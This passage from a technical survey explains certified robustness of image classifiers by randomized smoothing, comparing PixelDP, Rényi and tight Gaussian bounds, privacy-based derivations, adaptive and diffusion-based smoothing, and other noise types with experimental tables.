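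A perturbation of size r lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most r/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most r/σ. The top label therefore stays ahead for any r smaller than σ/2 times the original gap between the two, which is the certified radius. The original theorem covers only votes, but the result of Salman and colleagues also covers the averaged scores that PixelDP used in its main experiments, because h can take any value between 0 and 1.

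### How tight the bound is

Cohen and colleagues call their bound tight because nobody can improve it using only p_A and p_B. For every perturbation larger than R, there is a base classifier with exactly these two probabilities whose smoothed prediction changes. That classifier assigns the top label to the worst half-space from the proof, the runner-up to the half-space on the opposite side, and other labels to any space between them. This construction works in every direction, so the perturbations that provably cannot change the prediction, given only p_A and p_B, form exactly a ball in the 2-norm.

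The bound is also exact for a linear classifier with two labels, whose decision boundary is flat. Smoothing doesn't change such a classifier's predictions, and R equals the distance from the image to the boundary for any σ. A larger σ makes the votes less one-sided, which exactly cancels the increase in the factor σ in the formula.

For other classifiers, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true radius. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a single input value and σ = 1. The base classifier returns the label −1 between −0.61 and 0.61 and the label 1 everywhere else. At x = 0, the noisy input lands outside the interval with probability 0.54, so the smoothed label is 1 and the certified radius is 0.1. The noisy input is most likely to land inside the interval when x is at its center, so moving x in either direction only makes the label 1 more likely. The smoothed classifier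 therefore returns 1 everywhere, and its true radius is infinite. Adjusting the interval's width can make the certified radius arbitrarily small while the true radius stays infinite.

Real networks lie between these cases. Cohen and colleagues attacked correctly classified ImageNet images that they had certified with σ = 0.25. Their attack found adversarial examples within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the images, and within twice the radius for 53%. A stronger attack might find more, so these figures don't show how robust the other images are. Certifying a radius larger than R requires more information about the classifier than two probabilities.

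### The three bounds compared

If the votes go to only two labels, the bounds give the following radii:

| p_A | p_B | PixelDP | Li and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.06σ | 0.20σ | 0.25σ |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.235σ | 0.674σ | 0.842σ |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.555σ | 1.91σ | 2.33σ |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.569σ | 2.58σ | 3.09σ |

The Rényi bound gives 80% to 83% of the tight radius in every row, while PixelDP's bound never reaches 30%. Between the last two rows, the classifier becomes ten times less likely to err under noise. This adds 0.76σ to the tight radius but almost nothing to PixelDP's, because of the ceiling.

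The Rényi divergence gives a looser bound but remains useful because the divergences of independent noise sources add up when the sources act together. The Neyman-Pearson argument requires the density ratio of the combined noise, which can be too complicated to work with. Rose and Oprea therefore include Rényi divergences among their tools for certifying a whole training procedure with several kinds of randomness.

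### The certification procedure

Cohen and colleagues estimate p_A by sampling, as PixelDP does. Their procedure, CERTIFY, has four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Run it on n = 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound for p_A that fails with probability at most α = 0.001. (Here α is the permitted error and not the order of a divergence.)
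4. If the lower bound is above ½, return the candidate with the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), using the lower bound for p_A. Otherwise, abstain.

The first step is separate because if the same votes were used to choose the label and to estimate its probability, a label that got extra votes by chance would look more likely than it is. A wrong guess in the first step rarely does harm, because the wrong label will rarely get a lower bound above ½.

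The formula in step 4 comes from setting p_B to 1 − p_A, as if all other votes went to a single rival. In the experiments they mostly did, but when they don't, this simplified formula gives a smaller radius than the full one. With probabilities of 0.6 for the top label and 0.1 for the strongest rival, the full formula gives 0.77σ and the simplified one 0.25σ. If the top label has less than half the votes, CERTIFY abstains, even though the full formula can still give a positive radius.

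Sampling also brings back a ceiling. Even if all n votes go to the same label, the lower bound for p_A is only α^(1/n), so the radius can't exceed

R = σΦ⁻¹( α^(1/n) )

With α = 0.001, this gives:

| Runs | Lower bound for p_A | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

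Each tenfold increase in the number of runs raises the ceiling by less than the one before. The permitted error α has a much smaller effect than the number of runs. Reducing it from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the ceiling at 100,000 runs only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Unlike PixelDP's ceiling, this one is due to limited evidence, so more runs can raise it.

A second procedure, PREDICT, returns a label without a radius and needs far fewer runs. It compares the counts of the top two labels and abstains if their difference could be due to chance. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and 100 runs, it took 0.15 seconds per image, classified 65% of the images correctly, and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 runs, it abstained on 1%.

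An attacker can make PREDICT abstain even within the certified radius R. A perturbation slightly smaller than R can leave the top label with just over half the votes. The ideal smoothed classifier still returns the right label, but PREDICT will often abstain because the sampled vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues note that one could prove a variant of the theorem that guarantees a minimum lead for the top label throughout the radius.

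### Results on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues trained a residual network with 50 layers at three noise levels and certified 500 ImageNet test images:

| σ | Accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 | Certified at 2.0 | Certified at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

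With only 500 images, chance alone can shift each of the larger figures by about four percentage points either way. The zeros follow from the sampling ceiling, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.50. (A summary table in the paper lists the 19% at a radius of 2.0 under σ = 0.50, which this ceiling rules out.)

PixelDP's published results look much worse, since its ImageNet network with the same σ of 0.25 certified nothing at a radius of 0.1. But PixelDP used a different network, with the noise inside an autoencoder, and averaged scores over far fewer runs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bound.

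A fairer test applies all three bounds to the same votes from the same classifier, so that any difference in certified accuracy comes from the bounds themselves. Cohen and colleagues did this with their ImageNet network at σ = 0.25, and the tight bound gave the highest certified accuracy. The formulas limit the radius each bound can certify. With 100,000 runs, the limit is 0.14 for PixelDP's bound, about 0.81 for the Rényi bound and 0.95 for the tight bound. At a radius of 0.5, the tight bound certified 49% of the images and PixelDP's bound could certify none.

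Cohen and colleagues also compared smoothing with other certified defenses on smaller images. On CIFAR-10, a smoothed 110-layer network certified more images at every radius than the largest released model from Wong and Kolter's group. Even with the same small network as its base classifier, smoothing did better at all but the smallest radii. They attribute this advantage to the other method's training, which constrains the network so strongly that many of its weights become zero. Smoothing lets the base classifier learn whatever works under noise. However, its guarantee has a small probability of failing, while the other method's guarantee is certain.

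Cohen and colleagues argue that smoothing can certify a larger radius for larger images because they tolerate more noise, even though the formula for the radius doesn't include the number of pixels. If a classifier averages every block of two by two pixels, the noise in the average is half as strong, so the classifier can work with twice the σ and certify twice the radius. This only keeps the protection constant, because at double the resolution a visible change of the same strength covers four times as many pixels and so has twice the 2-norm.

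### What carried over from PixelDP

Cohen and colleagues replaced the bound but kept much of the rest. Their smoothed classifier is a version of PixelDP that adds Gaussian noise to the pixels and counts votes instead of averaging scores. They still trained on noisy images and used the Clopper-Pearson interval, which Lecuyer and colleagues had used for votes. They dropped ε and δ, the noise layers inside the network, and the sensitivity calculations those layers required.

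They also explained why ordinary training on noisy images works. Minimizing the usual loss on such images approximately maximizes a lower bound on the log-probability that the base classifier gives the correct label under noise, and that probability determines the radius. Training and prediction should use the same noise level. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a mismatch lowered certified accuracy, and too little training noise seemed to hurt more than too much.

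Because the new proof didn't involve differential privacy, Cohen and colleagues called the method randomized smoothing instead of PixelDP.

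## How a later form of privacy theory recovers the tight bound and extends it

Cohen and colleagues obtained their radius by asking how well a statistical test can tell two distributions apart. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) based a new definition of privacy on the same question. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) used this definition to derive the tight radius from a privacy guarantee, and to certify classifiers that process an image in several noisy steps, with each step depending on the results of earlier ones.

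### Privacy as a limit on guessing

Suppose an observer sees one output of a randomized computation and has to guess whether the input was an image x or the perturbed image x + e. A false alarm is a guess of x + e when the input was x, and a miss is a guess of x when the input was x + e. An observer who ignores the output and guesses x + e 5% of the time has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 95%. If the output contains information about the input, an observer who uses it well can achieve a lower miss rate at the same false-alarm rate.

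For each false-alarm rate α, there is a lowest miss rate that any test can achieve. A computation is f-differentially private if this lowest miss rate is at least f(α) for every α and every pair of neighboring inputs. Here f is a curve, not the classifier. Privacy is strongest when f(α) = 1 − α, because no test then beats blind guessing.

For Gaussian noise on the pixels, only the position along the direction of e helps the observer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the perturbation has a 2-norm of r, the observer has to tell a normal variable with mean 0 from one with mean μ = r/σ, both with standard deviation 1. The lowest possible miss rate is

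G_μ(α) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ )

Dong and colleagues call a computation that satisfies this curve μ-Gaussian differentially private. At μ = 0.5, a test with a 5% false alarm rate misses 87% of perturbations. An observer can reduce both error rates to 31% at μ = 1 and to 7% at μ = 3.

Dong and colleagues consider μ = 1 borderline for personal data and μ = 3 practically no protection. Certificates can tolerate larger values of μ than the protection of personal data can. For example, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the tight radius of 2.33σ corresponds to μ = 2.33.

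### The tight radius as a privacy result

Lyu and colleagues use the classifier as the test. Post-processing preserves the privacy guarantee, so the label from one noisy run satisfies the same curve f as the noisy image. As before, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the top label and the runner-up for the image x.

For the runner-up, take the test that guesses x + e whenever the run returns that label. Its false-alarm rate is p_B, so its miss rate is at least f(p_B). The runner-up's probability under attack is one minus the miss rate, which is at most

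1 − f(p_B)

For the top label, take the test that guesses x + e whenever the run returns any other label. Its false-alarm rate is 1 − p_A. It misses the perturbation exactly when the top label appears in spite of it, so the top label's probability under attack is at least

f(1 − p_A)

The prediction can't change as long as f(1 − p_A) is greater than 1 − f(p_B). With the Gaussian curve, the two limits become

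Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ )  and  Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ )

Cohen and colleagues had derived the same limits from half-spaces. The limits are equal at r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), the tight radius. The argument also covers averaged scores, because a test may return x + e with any probability between 0 and 1.

### What one pair of ε and δ leaves out

The older definition of privacy is a special case of the new one. A computation is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when it satisfies the curve

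f(α) = max( 0, 1 − δ − e^ε α, e^(−ε)(1 − δ − α) )

which consists of straight lines. For Gaussian noise, the smallest δ that is valid for a given ε is

δ(ε) = Φ( μ/2 − ε/μ ) − e^ε Φ( −μ/2 − ε/μ )

Each such pair gives two sloping lines, each of which touches the Gaussian curve at one point and lies below it everywhere else. The lines for all ε ≥ 0 together trace out the whole curve, so knowing every pair is equivalent to knowing μ. Dong and colleagues prove this equivalence for all symmetric curves. Differential privacy itself therefore loses no information about the noise, and the looseness of PixelDP's bound must come from how Lecuyer and colleagues summarized the noise.

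A single pair of ε and δ can still give the tight bound. For top-label and runner-up probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and a perturbation of 2.33σ, one exact pair is ε = 2.71 and δ = 0.35. The privacy inequality limits the runner-up's probability to e^2.71 · 0.01 + 0.35, or 0.50. PixelDP's condition then applies the inequality to the top label and guarantees it only (0.99 − 0.35)/e^2.71, or 0.04. But the inequality holds for every set of labels, including the set of all labels except the top one. Their combined probability can also rise to at most 0.50, so the top label's probability is at least 0.50, which is the tight bound.

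PixelDP's condition uses only one of the pair's two lines for each label. In this example, leaving out the other line is why the radius with exact values of δ was 1.32σ rather than the tight 2.33σ. If the votes are spread over more than two labels, the tight radius generally requires one pair for the top label and another for the runner-up. The best pairs depend on the image, so a certification procedure needs the whole curve.

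*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) states the certificate in this form. A prediction is robust if

max over ε of e^(−ε)(p_A − δ(ε))  +  max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p_B − δ(ε))  >  1

The first term is the lower limit for the top label, and the second is one minus the upper limit for the runner-up. Each maximum has its own ε, which can be negative. The line that PixelDP leaves out corresponds to a negative ε in the first term and a positive ε in the second.

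The curve also explains why the Rényi bound of Li and colleagues fell about a fifth short of the tight radius. Dong and colleagues show that one can calculate the Rényi divergence exactly from the trade-off curve. But the divergence loses some of the curve's information, because ranking computations by Rényi divergence doesn't always give the same order as ranking them by how hard they are to tell apart.

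### Several noisy looks at one image

Privacy theory gives the same tight radius as the proof by Cohen and colleagues. Its advantage over that proof is composition, a set of rules for calculating the combined privacy of several computations on the same input.

Call a computation on the image with fresh noise added to its result a noisy look. Suppose that one run of a classifier involves k looks, and that a perturbation of size r gives look i a privacy parameter of μ_i = r/σ_i. All the results together then satisfy the Gaussian curve with

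μ = √( μ_1² + … + μ_k² )

For two independent looks, the rule follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The perturbation shifts one result by μ_1 and the other by μ_2, measured in standard deviations of the noise. With the two results on perpendicular axes, the total shift is √(μ_1² + μ_2²). Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so only the size of the total shift matters. The rule still holds if a later look depends on earlier results, provided the designer fixes every μ_i in advance.

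The certified radius is therefore the usual one, with a combined noise level σ given by

1/σ² = 1/σ_1² + … + 1/σ_k²

Looking at an image twice with noise of σ = 0.71 gives the same privacy guarantee as looking once with σ = 0.5. Averaging two independent noisy copies with σ = 0.71 also gives a copy with σ = 0.5, so letting the second look depend on the first doesn't weaken the guarantee.

Only looks within the same run count toward this sum, not the many thousands of runs that estimate p_A.

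A single pair of ε and δ works much less well for composition. In an example from Dong and colleagues, ten purely private computations each have ε = 0.316, which adds up to ε = 3.16. With δ = 0.001, the smallest correct ε is 2.89, but this pair still describes the combined curve poorly. The Gaussian curve with μ = 1 stays within 0.013 of the combined curve everywhere.

Composition matters because many defenses that adapt to their input have no valid certificate. According to Lyu and colleagues, one such method chose a different σ for each image, but its analysis didn't account for that choice. An attacker who changes the image may also change σ, so a radius calculated with the σ for x does not guarantee the prediction at x + e.

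### Adaptive randomized smoothing

Lyu and colleagues applied the composition rule to ∞-norm attacks. If an image has d pixel values and an attacker can change each by up to r, the change can have a 2-norm as large as r√d. Ordinary smoothing has to protect against a change that large, even if most of the image is irrelevant background.

The method uses the image twice. The first time, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_1 to the whole image. A small network then turns the noisy image into a mask w, which gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1. During training, the network learns to give irrelevant pixels low weights.

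The second look multiplies the original image by the mask and adds new noise. An ∞-norm change of size r can change the masked image by at most r‖w‖₂, which is less than r√d if the mask removes anything. The second look therefore needs noise with a standard deviation of only

s = σ_2 ‖w‖₂ / √d

to have the same privacy parameter as a look at the full image with noise σ_2. This parameter is r√d/σ_2 whatever the mask looks like, so the designer can fix it in advance. An attacker may try to disrupt the mask, but the certificate covers this too, because the first look's parameter enters the total.

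The method then combines the two noisy images pixel by pixel. If m_1 and m_2 are a pixel's values in the first and second look and w_i is its weight in the mask, the combined value is c_1 m_1 + c_2 m_2, with

c_1 = s² / (σ_1² w_i² + s²)  and  c_2 = σ_1² w_i / (σ_1² w_i² + s²)

These coefficients give the correct brightness on average with the least possible noise. (The printed formulas omit the division by d in s².) An ordinary classifier labels the combined image. The whole procedure runs many times, and the votes give p_A and p_B. The certified ∞-norm radius is

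R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / ( 2√( d(1/σ_1² + 1/σ_2²) ) )

For example, suppose the relevant part of an image takes up one ninth of its area and the mask keeps exactly that part. With σ_1 = σ_2 = 0.71, the second look needs noise of only 0.24. After averaging, the relevant pixels have noise of 0.22 and the background 0.71. Ordinary smoothing with the same guarantee would put noise of 0.5 on every pixel. The formula for the radius hasn't changed, so any improvement must come from the classifier being right more often because the relevant part is less noisy.

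This advantage doesn't extend to 2-norm attacks. An attacker whose change is limited in 2-norm can put all of it on pixels the mask keeps, so the second look needs as much noise as before.

### Where the mask helps

To test the method, Lyu and colleagues pasted CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 by 32 pixels, near the edges of larger background photographs. The background made the input larger without adding useful information. They trained each network three times and certified 200 test images with 50,000 runs each. At σ = 1.0, the average accuracy at radius 0 was:

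| Image width in pixels | Ordinary smoothing | Fixed mask | Learned noise shape | Adaptive mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (no background) | 48.0% | 47.3% | 46.1% | 49.3% |
| 48 | 42.5% | 45.1% | 44.3% | 47.6% |
| 64 | 41.3% | 40.0% | 42.2% | 50.4% |
| 96 | 33.8% | 36.9% | 41.3% | 56.3% |

The fixed mask is the same for all images. UniCR, in the fourth column, learns the shape of the noise during training. At a width of 96, the adaptive mask beats it by 15 percentage points and ordinary smoothing by 22.5.

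The adaptive method's accuracy rises with the size of the background because the mask can remove a larger share of the image, which reduces the noise on the rest. The higher accuracy doesn't mean that the larger images are more robust. At the same σ and vote shares, the certified ∞-norm radius at a width of 96 is only a third of that at 32, so comparisons are fair only within a row.

The benchmark was designed to suit the method. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where the object usually fills the frame, the method gained 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points over ordinary smoothing in a test on all 10,000 images. Retuning the training of ordinary smoothing had already added 1.8 to 3.5 points, so at most noise levels the optimizer and training settings mattered more than the mask.

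A more natural test used photographs of faces from the CelebA collection. The classifier had to decide whether the mouth was slightly open, and random cropping moved the mouth around the picture:

| σ | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adaptive | Radius (∞-norm) | Certified, ordinary | Certified, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 94.3% | 97.0% | 0.002 | 68.3% | 84.7% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 94.3% | 0.004 | 45.0% | 79.3% |
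| 1.0 | 83.3% | 91.0% | 0.008 | 21.3% | 49.3% |

These are large gains in certified accuracy, although a radius of 0.004 is only about one of the 255 brightness steps. A fixed mask did little better than ordinary smoothing because the mouth could be almost anywhere. During training, the mask's values stayed close to 1 for every pixel.

The mask made little difference on unmodified ImageNet photographs. At σ = 0.5, it raised accuracy from 57.2% to 57.4% and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.001 from 48.9% to 50.5%. At σ = 1.0, it raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.005 from 21.7% to 23.1%. At σ = 0.25, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.7% when Lyu and colleagues trained the mask and the classifier together.

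The certified results on ImageNet may understate the mask's benefit, because the certification procedure abstains whenever the top label has less than half the votes. Without this rule, accuracy at σ = 1.0 is 47.9% with ordinary smoothing and 53.8% with the mask. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a certificate that uses the probabilities of all labels could certify some of these extra correct answers.

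Certifying one CIFAR-10 image with the mask took about 26 seconds, compared with 12 for ordinary smoothing. Using the extra time for more runs of ordinary smoothing would help little, because doubling the runs from 50,000 to 100,000 raises the largest certifiable radius by only about 4%. The mask is therefore worth the extra time when the relevant part of the image is small and its position varies, but probably not on ImageNet.

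### Privacy filters

The composition rule above requires the designer to fix every μ_i before the run. Sometimes it's useful to decide during the run how much noise to add to the next look. This requires a privacy filter, which adds up the privacy loss from all looks so far and blocks any look that would push the total over a budget set in advance.

For Gaussian noise, the filter can use the same sum of squares as before. Smith and Thakurta (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy*, proved that a run in which μ_1² + μ_2² + … never exceeds μ² satisfies the Gaussian curve with parameter μ. This holds even if each μ_i depends on all earlier results. Koskela, Tobaben and Honkela independently proved the same result at about the same time.

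Smith and Thakurta show that one noisy look with the full budget can imitate the whole sequence. For example, with a budget of μ = 1, the single look gives a noisy value W with standard deviation 1, whose mean is 0 if the input was x and 1 if it was x + e. The sum 0.6W + U, where U is independent noise with variance 0.64, imitates a look with μ_1 = 0.6 because it has the correct mean and a variance of 1. If the next look turns out to have μ_2 = 0.8, the combination 0.8W − 0.75U imitates it. This also has the correct mean and a variance of 1, and it is uncorrelated with the first result, as a real second look would be.

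The first result can be calculated without knowing the second parameter. The same construction works for any sequence of looks within the budget, with extra noise if they don't use all of it. Every such sequence is therefore post-processing of W and can't reveal more than W does.

### Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) used this filter to certify a much longer sequence of looks. It relies on a diffusion model, a network that generates images by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had already used such a model for smoothing. They added noise to an image once, removed it with the model in a single step, and classified the result. Denoising is post-processing, so it doesn't affect the certificate.

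Shpilevskiy and colleagues instead start from pure noise that contains nothing of the image x. At each step, the diffusion model predicts what the finished picture will look like. The method moves this prediction toward x by a fraction s, which was 0.8 or 0.9 in the experiments. It then mixes the result with the current noisy picture and adds fresh noise. If a_t is the weight of the prediction in the mixture at step t, the image x enters with weight s·a_t. A change of size r_i in pixel i shifts the result by s·a_t·r_i, so the step is a Gaussian look with

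μ_{t,i} = s·a_t·r_i / σ_{t,i}

where σ_{t,i} is the fresh noise on that pixel. The diffusion model calculates σ_{t,i} from the current picture, so nobody knows the privacy cost before the run begins. This is why the method needs a filter.

Each pixel has a budget of 1/σ², and each step uses (s·a_t/σ_{t,i})² of it. For σ = 2.0 the budget is 0.25. If each step uses 0.09 at s = 0.9, two steps leave 0.07. The method can then lower s to about 0.79 for one last guided step that uses the rest. The diffusion model then finishes the image without access to x, and a classifier labels it. For a perturbation with a 2-norm of r, combining the pixels' parameters by adding their squares gives a total parameter of r/σ. The certified radius is therefore the same as for ordinary smoothing with noise σ.

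The published pseudocode starts each pixel's budget at 1/σ, but the proof requires 1/σ². These values are equal at σ = 1.0. At σ = 2.0, a program that followed the pseudocode could use twice the permitted budget, and its certified radii would be about 40% too large.

Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested the method on 250 ImageNet photographs with an existing diffusion model and a classifier that is 88.6% accurate on clean images. They used 20 denoising steps and 10,000 runs per image. DensePure, an earlier method by Xiao and colleagues, adds noise to the image once and then removes it in many steps. In the variants with five votes, the denoising steps that don't use x run five times from the same noisy picture, and the most common label becomes the result of the run. Certified accuracy at radius 0 was:

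| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising (Carlini) | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| DensePure, five votes | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| Adaptive, one vote | 58.8% | 40.8% | 27.6% |
| Adaptive, five votes | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |
| Adaptive, finished in one step | 61.2% | 44.8% | 31.2% |

The adaptive method with five votes has the highest accuracy at σ = 1.5 and 2.0, but it leads DensePure with five votes by only three and two images, respectively. One-step denoising has the highest accuracy at σ = 1.0.

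The variant in the last row is more promising. It completes the picture in a single step once the budget is used up, and it beats one-step denoising by 16 and 11 images at the two higher noise levels. Both methods finish the same way, so the gain probably comes from the guided steps. The partly finished picture contains some of the diffusion model's own predictions, so it has less noise than a noisy copy of x. But the model can fill in the wrong details, for example by turning a blurry dog into a sharp cat.

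Twenty steps in each of 10,000 runs require 200,000 evaluations of the diffusion model per image, compared with 10,000 for one-step denoising. Finishing in one step reduces this number, and voting increases it. This is a lot of computation for a gain of a few percentage points on 250 images. Still, the experiment shows that a sound certificate can cover a long sequence of steps in which earlier results determine the amount of noise.

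### Filters for other kinds of noise

Gaussian filters work well because two Gaussian curves never cross, so the look with the larger μ is easier to detect at every false-alarm rate. With other kinds of noise, one look may be easier to detect at low false-alarm rates and another at high ones. A procedure that chooses between two such looks after seeing an earlier result can reveal more than it would if the designer had fixed either look in advance.

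Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026) constructed such a case in *f-Differential Privacy Filters* for the obvious filter, which combines the exact curves of all looks so far and stops before the result falls below a chosen limit. In their example, either of two continuations can follow the first look, and the filter permits both. If the result of the first look determines which one follows, the whole procedure violates the limit. Every look ignores its input with probability one half and otherwise adds Gaussian noise to it, so even a small departure from plain Gaussian noise can invalidate the filter.

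*Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, including Lecuyer, 2026) independently identifies the same problem. It proves that, apart from some degenerate cases, the obvious filter is valid for every budget only if no two possible combined curves cross. Purely private computations fail this condition, because their combined curves can cross even though ε ranks the individual ones. However, if the budget is a pair (ε, δ), the true values exceed it by a factor that grows only polylogarithmically with 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of rounds.

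None of this affects adaptive randomized smoothing, where the designer fixes the privacy curve of both looks in advance. For fixed curves, the composition theorem of Dong and colleagues holds for any kind of noise, but the combined curve is hard to calculate when the looks use different kinds. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* solves this by working with δ(ε), which existing privacy software can combine numerically. A single certificate can then account for randomness from both training and prediction.

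## Other noise and other kinds of perturbation

Cohen and colleagues' tight radius applies to Gaussian noise and perturbations with a limited 2-norm. An attacker may face a different limit, such as the total change over all pixels (the 1-norm), the number of changed pixels (the 0-norm) or the largest change to any pixel value (the ∞-norm). The first two call for other kinds of noise. For the third, nobody has found noise that does much better than Gaussian noise on large images, and proofs explain why.

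### Laplace noise and the 1-norm

With Laplace noise of scale λ on the pixels, ε is r/λ and PixelDP's certified radius in the 1-norm is, as before,

(λ/2) · ln(p_A/p_B)

Li and colleagues obtained a different radius from the same noise:

−λ · ln(1 − p_A + p_B)

As the order of the Rényi divergence goes to infinity, the divergence between the noise around x and the noise around x + e approaches r/λ, and the divergence needed to change the winning class approaches −ln(1 − p_A + p_B).

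PixelDP's radius and the radius of Li and colleagues both follow from pure differential privacy, and neither is always larger. PixelDP applies the privacy inequality to the top label. Applying it instead to all the other labels together shows that the top label's probability remains at least 1 − e^ε(1 − p_A). Li and colleagues' radius follows from requiring this bound to exceed e^ε p_B, the upper limit on the runner-up's probability. A certificate can use whichever radius is larger.

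Teng and colleagues found the tight radius for two labels in 2019. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues derived the same radius, −λ ln(2(1 − p_A)), by a different method in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020). The formula of Li and colleagues reduces to this when p_B = 1 − p_A, so their bound was already tight for two labels.

With more than two labels, the trade-off curve of Laplace noise shows how the two radii fit together. *Differentially Private Multivariate Statistics with an Application to Contingency Table Analysis* (2022) gives the curve for a shift of t as F(F⁻¹(1 − α) − t), where F is the cumulative distribution function of Laplace noise with scale 1. The argument that turned the Gaussian curve into a radius now gives

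R = (λ/2) · ( F⁻¹(p_A) − F⁻¹(p_B) )

If the top label has at most half the votes, this is PixelDP's radius. If it has more than half, R is −(λ/2) ln(4(1 − p_A)p_B). That equals the radius of Li and colleagues when there are only two labels, and it exceeds both older radii when there are more:

| p_A | p_B | PixelDP | Li and colleagues | Trade-off curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.69λ | 0.36λ | 0.69λ |
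| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.90λ | 0.69λ | 0.92λ |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.69λ | 0.92λ | 0.92λ |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.30λ | 3.91λ | 3.91λ |

The curve describes a change to a single pixel value. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) proves that this one-dimensional calculation is enough for every perturbation with the same 1-norm, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading the change over several pixels.

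Lecuyer and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise on CIFAR-10 at an attack bound of 0.1. The Laplace network certified predictions up to a 1-norm of 0.22, and the Gaussian network up to 0.19. At a radius of 0.19, certified accuracy was 73% with Laplace noise and 65.4% with Gaussian noise. The Laplace network had λ = 0.1, so the tight formula would increase a radius of 0.22 to 0.37 for a prediction with only one rival class.

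*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 under both radii. At a 1-norm of 0.5, accuracy is 55.7% with PixelDP's radius and 60.4% with that of Teng and colleagues. At 1.0, it is 33.2% and 38.8%, and from 2.0 onward the two are within one percentage point. The paper's own method reaches 84.3% at 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0, but those figures depend on its linear approximation of the network, whereas the other two radii hold for any network.

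### A better shape for the noise

Yang and colleagues certified more predictions against 1-norm attacks with uniform noise, which adds to each pixel a value drawn evenly from the range −λ to λ. The noisy copies of x then fill a cube, and a perturbation shifts this cube. If the perturbation has a 1-norm of r, at most a share r/(2λ) of the cube leaves its old position. Uniform noise is therefore differentially private with ε = 0 and δ = r/(2λ). The top label has to lead by more than 2δ, which gives the radius that appears in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020):

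R = λ(p_A − p_B)

A fair comparison gives all three kinds of noise the same standard deviation. Measured in standard deviations, the 1-norm radii for two labels are:

| p_A | p_B | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.70 | 2.33 | 2.77 |

Uniform noise is best when the vote is close, but it can never certify a radius of more than 1.73 standard deviations. Laplace noise does better than Gaussian noise only when p_A is above about 0.95. *UniCR* (2022), which computes radii numerically for many kinds of noise, likewise found that Gaussian noise gave the largest radius for most values of p_A.

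In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, uniform noise was clearly ahead. They used 100,000 runs per image, and each figure is the best among several networks trained with different amounts of noise:

| Dataset | Noise | Certified at 0.5 (1-norm) | At 1.0 | At 2.0 | At 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Laplace | 48% | 40% | 26% | 14% |
| ImageNet | Uniform | 55% | 49% | 42% | 25% |
| ImageNet | Uniform, stability training | 60% | 55% | 48% | 39% |
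| CIFAR-10 | Laplace | 61% | 39% | 16% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform | 70% | 59% | 43% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform, stability training | 70% | 60% | 47% | 28% |

Yang and colleagues explain the result geometrically. Among noise shapes of a fixed volume, the best is the one that has the least volume outside its old position after the attacker shifts it in the worst permitted direction. This shape is a Wulff crystal, named after a physicist who studied in 1901 how crystals minimize their surface energy. For the 2-norm it is a ball. For the 1-norm it is a cube, whereas Laplace noise has diamond-shaped contours that match the norm. The optimality proof for general noise covers only predictions in which the top label barely has a majority. This is consistent with the first table in this subsection, where uniform noise loses its lead at 0.99.

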